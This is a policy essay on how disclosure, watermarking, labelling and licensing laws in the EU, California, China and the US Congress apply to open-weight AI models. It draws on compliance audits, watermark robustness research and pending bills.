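Congress could also override the law. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would, for three years, override state laws on how AI models are built, and Trahan's office named AB 2013 as one of them, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By mid-September no part of the package had reached the House floor. The draft's companion bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, so most of the smaller developers that AB 2013 covers would have no comparable federal duty.

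Another federal proposal, Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, first introduced in 2024, would let copyright holders subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer trained on their work. A developer that ignored the subpoena would face a presumption that it had copied the work. An author could then find out whether a developer had trained on a particular book, which neither the EU summary nor AB 2013 allows. But many people who modify open models have no known address or training records, so a subpoena would not work against them.

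### How well developers have complied

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the EU training-content summaries that developers had published by January 2026. They turned the EU template into 242 questions and gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, with extra weight for important questions. Each summary received a transparency score, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, based on whether people can find and understand it. One evaluator scored each document and another checked the result.

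No public summaries were found from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four smaller developers had published one, and Microsoft had posted a similar document without calling it a public summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
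| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article on the results by the same researchers, argues that if small open-source teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. That is persuasive about cost, but these few teams published before anyone could fine them and were probably keener on openness than most. The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a low score does not prove a breach. Outsiders usually have no training records to check a summary against, so even one that scores well may be untrue.

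The large companies began to publish training-data summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August, with average grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had said which websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so website owners could not check whether their pages were included. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues discuss such gaps in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), where they compare data disclosure to nutrition labels and argue that it often misses its aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on effective disclosure.

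By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently lacked one. European open-model projects such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France had the best grades. But not all open models had good summaries. DeepSeek-V4 received D+ on both measures, and the lab could not find a summary for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi models and Alibaba's Qwen models were on neither list, so the real number of missing summaries is probably higher.

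The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data because they had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the companies or their countries. Such requests come before any formal investigation.

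Authors and other copyright holders have little part in this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. A business that builds on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and employees or contractors can report anonymously. An author who finds no summary for a model can use neither route and would have to go to court or a mediator.

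### Following the data through a chain of models

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and publishes the weights with a full summary of the training data. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb. The company has its crawl records and dataset files, so it can answer questions the summary doesn't answer.

Two strangers then fine-tune the model, each on 50 million tokens. A medical student uses posts from a patients' forum, and a crime fiction fan uses scanned novels. Each run takes about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.0005 per cent of the original training compute, so neither person has to publish anything in the EU. California's law may require a short statement from each. In practice, the only public record is whatever they choose to write on the model card.

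Many people publish models without a model card. Nearly all the most popular models have one, but Blankvoort and colleagues cite a broader analysis of Hugging Face that found cards for only 44.2 per cent of models. If the student and the fan don't write down what they used, nobody else will know.

A third stranger merges the two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. This uses no training data, so the stranger has nothing to summarise under AB 2013. The EU template has a field for models made from "one or more" earlier models, but the stranger has to fill it in only if they count as a provider, which is doubtful for someone who merges models. Even then, the field covers only earlier models already placed on the EU market, and two hobbyists' free uploads may not qualify.

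Finally, a fourth stranger compresses the merged model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file from about 16 gigabytes to 4. This person may know only the model's name.

A patient who suspects that the compressed model contains their forum posts has to work backwards through all these people. The company that trained the base model can truthfully say it never used the forum. The person who compressed the model and the person who merged it can only name the models they started from. Only the student can say whether the posts were used, and the student may have used a pseudonym and deleted the page.

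In practice, the original model may not have a summary at all. SpeakLeash's summary describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, but Mistral had not published any summaries when Blankvoort and colleagues checked. SmolLM3 also came from an earlier model without a summary, and they were unsure what the law requires in that case. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, so the summaries of newer models built on them will keep referring to missing documents for some time.

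Software licence terms can get lost along the same path. Chae and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from. A user who notices only the MIT label could miss a restriction. Even a correct label would not settle the patient's question or the novelists', because a standard open-source licence for the weights does not include permission from the owners of the training data.

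### Can outsiders establish where a model came from?

The simplest way to check a model's origin is to read the files that come with its weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, and found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can edit those files, but the weights are harder to disguise.

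Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. An investigator with both sets of weights can compare them position by position, and a close match across billions of numbers is almost impossible by chance. Someone could defeat a simple comparison by reordering or rescaling parts of the model without changing how it behaves, so a careful investigator has to look for patterns that survive such changes.

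In the example, let W be the weights of the base model, and let a and b be the changes that the student and the crime-fiction fan made. The merged model is then:

M = W + (a + b) / 2

If the fan's model has disappeared but the student's is still online, an investigator can recover b by subtracting W and half of a from M, then doubling the result. That would rebuild the fan's model but would not identify any of the novels in its training data. Compression makes this harder because the rounding errors can be larger than the changes from fine-tuning. The link to the base model would still be obvious, but the link to each fine-tuned model would be less certain.

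When a host offers a model only as a service, the investigator cannot see the weights and has to compare models' answers to the same prompts. Unrelated models trained on similar web pages also give similar answers, so false alarms become a serious problem in a wide search. If a test caught 90 per cent of true descendants and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other models, a search of 200,000 models with 500 true descendants would flag 450 correctly and 1,995 wrongly. Fewer than one in five of the flagged models would be descendants, so such a result could justify questioning the developer but would not be enough to justify a fine.

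Other tests check whether a particular text was in the training data. A model usually predicts a text a little better if it was trained on it, so the investigator measures how well the model predicts the text. But common phrases and famous quotations are easy to predict anyway, and the signal from a single text is often very weak. If training shifts the average score by a tenth of the normal variation between texts, the test will rank a text from the training data above an unseen one only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

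Many texts together give much stronger evidence. With n suspect texts and n similar texts that the model cannot have seen, the difference measured in standard errors is roughly:

z = 0.1 × √(n / 2)

With 2,000 texts in each group, z is about 3.2, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The patients' forum could gather good evidence from thousands of posts, while one patient with one post could not. The unseen texts must match the suspect ones in style and date, or the test may only detect that the unseen texts are newer.

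These tests work better on open weights than on closed models, because the investigator can read the model's exact predictions and run as many tests as needed. In the example, they could also compare the student's model with the base. If only the student's model predicts the forum posts unusually well, the posts were probably introduced during the student's training. The tests make up for some of the missing paperwork, though they work best when the investigator already suspects a particular source.

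### Distillation

Training on another model's outputs is the hardest case for disclosure. Suppose a developer asks a closed model a million questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model may benefit from every book the closed model learned from, even though its developer never had a copy of any of them. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal the connection, because the new model's training started from its own random weights.

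The Commission foresaw part of this problem and requires a provider that generates synthetic data to name the general-purpose model it used, if that model is on the market, and link to the model's summary. For any other model, the provider must describe the model's training data if it knows what the data was. AB 2013 is weaker because it requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it.

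The EU rule has a gap for data that somebody else generated. If a third party collects a closed model's answers and posts them as a free public dataset, a developer that trains on them reports them under public datasets. The developer then has to give the dataset's name and a link on the form, but doesn't have to name the model that generated the answers. If the dataset doesn't count as large, a general description is enough. Similarly, a developer that scrapes web pages written with AI may not know which model wrote them.

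Developers also have a reason not to disclose distillation, because leading AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competitors. An honest entry on the form could amount to admitting a breach of contract. Disclosure is also becoming politically riskier. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, and CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. Training-data summaries could help settle such disputes if governments trusted them, but on present evidence they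 are too vague.

Even careful developers have trouble with the form's section on synthetic data. It was Hugging Face's worst section, scoring 60 per cent for transparency and zero for usefulness, because Hugging Face left out the field for models on the market and put the information in the wrong place. Microsoft's document scored 9 per cent for transparency and zero for usefulness.

The company whose model supplied the answers may be the best remaining source of information. If it runs a closed service, it can search its records for accounts that sent unusually many systematic questions. If someone downloads an open-weight model and generates the answers on their own machine, the company has no such records, and only that person can say where the data came from.

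## Can labelling laws bind AI that people run on their own machines?

Labelling laws bind the companies that supply AI tools, but they have little effect on pictures people make at home with open-weight models. The EU requires whoever supplies a finished AI system to mark its output, but lets private individuals post deepfakes without a label. California places the duty on whoever produces the generator, and has tried to bind later users through the software licence. China goes furthest by also requiring people who post AI-made content to declare it.

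Labelling laws also face a technical limit. Most marks come from software that runs alongside the model, so the output has no mark when someone runs the same weights with different software. Developers can instead train a mark into the weights, but the marks of this kind tested so far tend to fade when people fine-tune the model.

### Whom the three laws bind

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates images, sound, video or text to put a machine-readable mark in the output and give people a way to check for it. A deployer who publishes a deepfake, or some kinds of AI-written text on matters of public interest, must label it visibly. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking output, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains.

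Article 50's marking duty applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and image apps, and a model is only one component of a system. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a developer who uploads an open-weight model on its own therefore has no marking duty. Someone who builds the same model into an app and supplies it in the EU does have one, even if the app is free and open-source, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50.

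The Commission encourages model developers to build in marking anyway, because it would help the businesses that use their models. If a model poses systemic risk, marking may also be part of the developer's duty to reduce that risk. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, an early draft of the EU's code of practice on marking went further and suggested encoding a mark in the weights of open-weight models during training.

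People who modify a system can become providers much more easily under the labelling rules than under the rules for general-purpose models. In one example from the guidelines, a company that modifies an existing generator, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of a new system. The guidelines mention no minimum amount of computation for the modification. A hobbyist who gives away an altered app could still argue that they never supplied it in the course of a commercial activity.

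The AI Act's labelling rules mostly do not apply to home users. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the deployer's duties, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the exemption covers making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. The exemption ends once the person regularly earns money from the activity. Other laws, such as those on defamation or intimate images, still apply.

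The code of practice, published in June 2026, is voluntary, but providers who sign it can more easily prove that they comply with the Act. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires several layers of marking. The reason, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* notes, is that the Commission has not found any single technique that meets the Act's standard. Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work with one another by 2 February 2027. The law firm Freshfields lists several ways to do this, including a shared detector and a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use.

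This is demanding for a volunteer project that supplies a complete image app. The law requires only what is technically feasible, but the European Commission judges feasibility objectively, regardless of a provider's resources. Volunteers could use somebody else's marking tool and detector, but they would remain responsible for whether those tools worked. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small businesses.

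#### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A later law, AB 853, postponed its start to 2 August 2026. The legislature then rewrote much of the Act in SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately.

The original Act covered only generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The new text, in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. That person must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but need not mark text. The mark must contain the producer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Producers must offer a free tool for checking the marks or direct users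 to someone else's. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

California has no exemption for open weights. It defines a generative AI system as an AI that can generate synthetic content, which probably includes a published model as well as a finished app. Now that the user threshold is gone, anyone who uploads an altered image model may be a covered producer, with a duty to mark whatever the model generates. AB 853 also places a duty on sites that host such models.

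In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that worked on the EU's marking rules describe the EU and Californian regimes as aligned. That is fair for a large closed service, which can use much the same technology to comply with both. It is less true of open weights, because a developer who publishes an image model on its own falls outside Article 50 but is probably still covered by the Californian Act.

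#### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services that generate content to add a hidden label to each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Services must also add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first make the user's own labelling duties clear and then keep a record for at least six months.

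The Measures also require anyone who posts AI-made content on a public platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must check the file's metadata and label the post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden label. If it finds no hidden label but the user has declared the content, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of generation, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content.

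The Measures have no separate rules for open-weight models. A developer who only publishes weights is not obviously running an online generation service, so the first set of duties may not apply. But the duty to declare arises when someone posts the content, so it covers a picture made on a home computer as well as one from a commercial service.

| | EU, Article 50 | California, as amended | China |
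|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for existing generators | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Who adds the hidden mark | Provider of the AI system | Producer of the generator | Online generation service |
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer of bare open weights | No duty; encouraged to mark | Probably covered | No specific rule |
| Private person posting a deepfake | No duty to label | No duty to label | Must declare it |
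| Social platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Large ones must show standard provenance data from 2027 | Must check and label |

### California's attempt to use the software licence

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) tried to address developers' loss of control over a generator after its release. A developer who licensed a generator to someone else had to require by contract that the licensee keep the generator's ability to add the hidden mark. If the developer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

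That works when two companies have signed a contract. Suppose the company behind an image app pays a developer for a model and disables the mark. The developer knows who the customer is, can cut off support and updates, and can sue if the customer carries on.

California's requirement works badly with a free public licence. The standard open-source licences do not require users to preserve a watermark, and the copyright grant in Apache 2.0, one of the most common, is expressly irrevocable, so a developer who used it could hardly keep the power to revoke that California required. Most of the popular models that Chae and colleagues studied had permissive licences of this type. A custom licence would have solved the problem in California, but the developer might have lost the EU's open-source exemption, which depends on the freedom to modify.

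A bigger difficulty is that the developer may not know who the users are, for example if a pseudonymous account uploads a version without the mark and 10,000 people download it. The clause was also aimed at a licensee who had modified the system, so even a perfectly enforced revocation would not have covered people who only downloaded the modified version.

SB 1000 replaced this clause. A staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), gives compatibility with common licensing practices as a reason. Under the final text, the developer only has to notify licensees of their legal obligations when it grants the licence. A notice on the download page could plausibly meet this requirement.

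The developer must still act if it knows that an "identifiable" licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies. Within 72 hours it must either end that licensee's permission or send a warning. A licensee who receives a warning has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back. If no satisfactory report arrives, the developer must report the licensee to California's attorney general. The developer has no duty to monitor what licensees do.

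This rule is more realistic, and it no longer depends on revoking an irrevocable licence. But it gives developers a reason not to look for altered copies, since their duties begin only once they know of one. A researcher could trigger those duties by sending the developer a link to a copy. It is less clear whether the owner of a pseudonymous account is "identifiable". The developer can message the account, which may be enough for a warning, but the attorney general would still need to find out who owns it.

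TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that an earlier version of the law left developers to police their customers, and wanted licensees to be directly responsible. The final law puts a direct duty on licensees who have been warned, but a statutory duty is hardly easier to enforce than a contractual one against a person who cannot be found.

### What stays when someone else runs the model

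#### Metadata

Content Credentials is the most widely used system for marking content with metadata. The service that generates an image writes a short record of how it made the image and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the record or the image since.

A valid signature is strong evidence, but most ordinary photographs have no signature, so its absence proves almost nothing. The record also exists only if the software running the model writes it. Someone who downloads the weights can run them in another program, which may add different metadata or none.

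#### A watermark added during or after generation

A program can watermark an image by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern that people do not notice but a detector can find. The pattern runs through the whole picture, so it can survive some resizing or compression that would destroy the image's metadata.

Text has no pixels, so a program has to influence the choice of words. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a method that divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token, using a secret rule based on the preceding text. The program then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that knows the rule counts them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is:

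z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. An unmarked passage of 400 tokens would have about 200 green ones by chance. If the detector finds 240, z is 4, a score that about one unmarked passage in 30,000 would reach by chance. With 40 tokens and the same share of green ones, z is about 1.3, so the method provides little evidence about short posts.

Both kinds of watermark depend on a program outside the weights. A closed service can apply them to every output because it controls that program. A developer can include the same program with an open-weight release, but people who run the model with other software will not have it.

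#### A watermark trained into the weights

The remaining option is to train the model so that the mark appears in whatever it generates. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) did this for image models that first produce a compressed description of a picture and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder so that every image contained a hidden string of 48 bits.

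To check an image, a detector reads 48 bits from it and compares them with the developer's string. An unrelated image should match about half of them. The chance that it matches at least 41 is roughly one in three million, so a developer can require that many matches and rarely flag a genuine photograph. In the researchers' tests, the method identified more than 90 per cent of generated images even after they were cropped to a tenth of their original content, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

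A mark of this kind is especially important for open weights because it is the only one of these marks that remains without the user's cooperation when someone runs the unmodified model on their own machine.

### How well built-in watermarks last

People often fine-tune open models for reasons unrelated to watermarks, usually on examples that have no watermark. Ordinary training doesn't reward the model for keeping the watermark pattern, so fine-tuning can weaken it as a side effect.

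In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate watermarked text. The models learned to produce the watermark without any outside program, but lost this ability when the researchers fine-tuned them on normal text.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider set of watermarking methods for language models against common changes, including fine-tuning, merging and compression, and found that existing methods were not durable. This is a serious weakness even when nobody is trying to remove the watermark, because many popular downloads are fine-tuned or compressed versions of other models.

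A mark in an image model may survive somewhat better, depending on where it is. Hobbyists who teach an image model a new style usually change the part that composes the picture and leave the decoder alone, so a mark in the decoder could survive. This protects against accidental removal, but a determined person with full access to the weights can still remove the mark, as later research has shown with Stable Signature.

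*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a watermark for image models that lasts through fine-tuning but appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A developer could use it, much like a comparison of weights, to prove that somebody's model descends from its own. It would not help identify AI-generated pictures on a social network, because ordinary users would not have included the trigger.

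These results make California's standard hard to apply to open weights. A mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only to the extent technically feasible. For a model that anyone can retrain, little may be feasible yet, so a developer could reasonably claim to comply with a mark that lasts only until the first fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and considers the right approach for text far from clear.

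### How many generators mark their output

Before the law required it, most image generators did not mark their output adequately. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University (2025) examined 50 widely used image-generation systems and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38 per cent and visible labels for deepfakes in only 18 per cent. The share with adequate marking has probably risen since Article 50 began to apply. The study also counted each system equally, however many images it produces, so the figures do not show what share of all AI images had a mark.

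A mark also has to lead to a label that people can see. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that it had posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on large social platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of them. A good part of the problem at the time was therefore that platforms failed to label content from well-known commercial tools, which did not involve open-weight models.

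According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), California's rules require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, show it to users and let them inspect it, rather than remove it. The duty starts on 1 January 2027, according to Seers' *California's AI Transparency Act*. Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains no equivalent duty. The European Commission does not count a platform that merely distributes other people's content as a deployer, and only "strongly encourages" it to preserve marks. However, the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation.

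### Two pictures on their way to a social platform

Suppose somebody in Lisbon asks a closed AI service for a realistic photograph of a local bridge on fire. The service generates the picture, watermarks the pixels and attaches a signed record to the file. The user saves the picture and posts it as a joke.

When the platform makes a smaller copy for display, it may drop the signed record, but the watermark has a good chance of surviving. If the platform looks for either one, it can put a label under the post. If it does not, a journalist who suspects the picture is AI-generated can still run it through the service's public detector. The user has no duty to label the picture, because this is personal use, and none of these steps requires their help.

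To make a similar picture at home, a neighbour downloads an open-weight image model that a stranger has fine-tuned on news photographs, and runs it with a free program written by volunteers. The original developer and the stranger published only weights, so Article 50 did not require a mark from either of them. The volunteers supplied software without a model, which the guidelines probably treat as a component. There may be no provider of a complete AI system anywhere in the chain.

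I doubt that any authority would treat the neighbour as a provider for putting the parts together. One could argue for it, because the Commission treats a company that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. But it would be strange to exempt private people from labelling their deepfakes and then make them responsible for watermarking them.

The neighbour's picture therefore arrives without a signed record. If the original model had a mark in its weights, the mark may not have survived the fine-tuning. The platform can use software that estimates whether a picture is artificial, but it has no reliable mark to read. Under California's rules, the original developer and the stranger might both have broken the law, but the platform would still have no record to display.

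In China the neighbour would have to declare that the picture was AI-generated when posting it. An honest person might do so, and many harmless jokes would be labelled as a result, but someone who wanted to cause panic would not. Detection would then depend on whether the platform noticed other traces. The duty does not make the picture easier to recognise, but it gives the authorities a reason to punish the poster afterwards.

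### Is it worth marking only some AI content?

Marking AI images can be useful even if not every home user complies, because most people who make them use convenient commercial services and are not trying to deceive anyone. Their images can still mislead people outside the original audience, and a mark lets those viewers find out that a dramatic picture began as a joke or an advertisement. Marks also let platforms label large numbers of posts automatically and help researchers measure how much AI content is circulating.

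Labelling some pictures may lead people to treat unmarked ones as genuine. The sponsor of SB 1000 raised this concern about visible labels, and the new law dropped the requirement to offer users one. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy welcomed most of the bill but objected to this change, arguing that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where something came from.

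A made-up example shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 come from AI, and it finds marks on 720 of those. The remaining 9,280 unmarked pictures include 280 from AI, so an unmarked picture has about a 3 per cent chance of being artificial, compared with 10 per cent for a picture chosen at random from the whole platform. A missing mark is therefore evidence that a picture is not from AI, and a viewer who trusts unmarked pictures a little more is right on average.

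Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 AI pictures are deliberate fakes, all made with tools that do not add marks. These fakes make up 0.5 per cent of all pictures and 0.54 per cent of the unmarked ones, so marking has not helped anyone to spot them. Viewers who have learned to trust pictures without labels will be more easily fooled by these fakes.

Evidence from a related field suggests that people become less wary of unlabelled content when other content is labelled. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed Americans true and false news headlines and asked which they would share. When no headline had a warning, participants said they would share 29.8 per cent of the false ones. When some false headlines had a warning, participants said they would share 16.1 per cent of those, but 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without one. These were fact-checkers' warnings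 on news stories, so AI labels on pictures could have a larger or smaller effect.

The same study found that the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing warning then no longer implied that someone had checked the story. California is trying something similar. The Assembly committee describes a plan to label AI content as fake and much real content as real, and to display both labels online. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users attach a signed record to what they capture. A home-made fake would then have neither label, and viewers could learn to regard it as unproven.

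That will take years, since old cameras will remain in use and many people will have good reasons not to attach a record to their photographs. It also creates a new risk for honest people, such as a witness with a cheap phone whose genuine video has no proof of origin. I still think partial marking is worth having, because it helps with ordinary content and the false reassurance depends partly on how platforms present the result. A platform that finds no mark should tell users that the picture's origin is unknown, and it should display a tick or the word "authentic" only when a signed record from a camera supports it.

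## How would a government licence apply to an open-weight release?

A government licensing requirement could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, but it could do little about copies that people have already downloaded. Because it takes effect mainly before release, licensing has more power over open-weight models than any other kind of AI law. It is also the most likely to end the open release of frontier models, since officials have good reason to refuse an approval they cannot take back.

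No American statute yet requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Several bills in Congress would change that. Even without such a statute, the Trump administration held back at least one model in 2026. China requires approval for AI services offered to the public, but not for the weights.

### Early proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework that included a licence for the most sophisticated general-purpose models. The framework did not explain what revoking a licence would achieve once the public had the weights.

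California's SB 1047 addressed that problem in 2024, though it was not a licensing bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, frontier developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, build in the ability to shut a model down, assess its risks and accept outside audits. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model with an unreasonable risk of enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Developers would have made that judgement themselves, without needing government approval.

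Open-source developers objected strongly to the shutdown duty because they cannot shut down a model on someone else's computer. The final text limited the duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers could comply with this, but the duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

SB 1047 was much stricter about modified models. A fine-tuner would have become the responsible developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spending more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the altered model would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not enable a critical harm. Anyone planning an open release would therefore have had to work out what strangers could do with a few million dollars of extra training. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only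 the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

In December 2024 a group of US senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill, S.5616, to create an AI Safety Review Office that would oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a model unless they complied. The bill counts open-source release as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the programme by giving the model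 away.

This bill requires developers to take part in the tests but does not require them to pass. A developer could apparently cooperate fully, get alarming results and still publish. The Department of Energy would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include a true licence.

Even if the government could test models but not block their release, it would need people to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that assigns the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The paper warns that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that the government could do the testing itself, since there are roughly five frontier laboratories.

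### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It reports no exception for open weights in any of them.

#### The MONITOR Act

Hashim and colleagues call only one of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test it. Targeted News Service dates the bill's introduction to 3 December 2026.

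Publishing weights is a release in the ordinary sense, so a licence of this kind would cover it unless the law made an exception. The advantage for open weights is that they stay private by default if officials are slow or undecided.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

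The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a further emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months. This order is unfortunate for open weights because, during those months, the government could halt models but would lack the routine testing that could show, before publication, which ones to halt.

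#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the Act's backers, praises it as a uniform alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". The Act requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and lets the government step in if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not require approval before release.

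The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines deployment in much the same words as the California and New York laws, so publishing weights plainly counts as deployment.

The bill also covers a company that starts with a closed service and publishes the weights later. "Releasing a model weight" counts as a substantial modification if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and the developer would then have to publish a new report. This is sensible because the first assessment may have relied on filters and account bans that a downloaded copy lacks.

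The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains how the emergency power works:

- The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model.
- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
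- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
- The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
- Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach is a crime.

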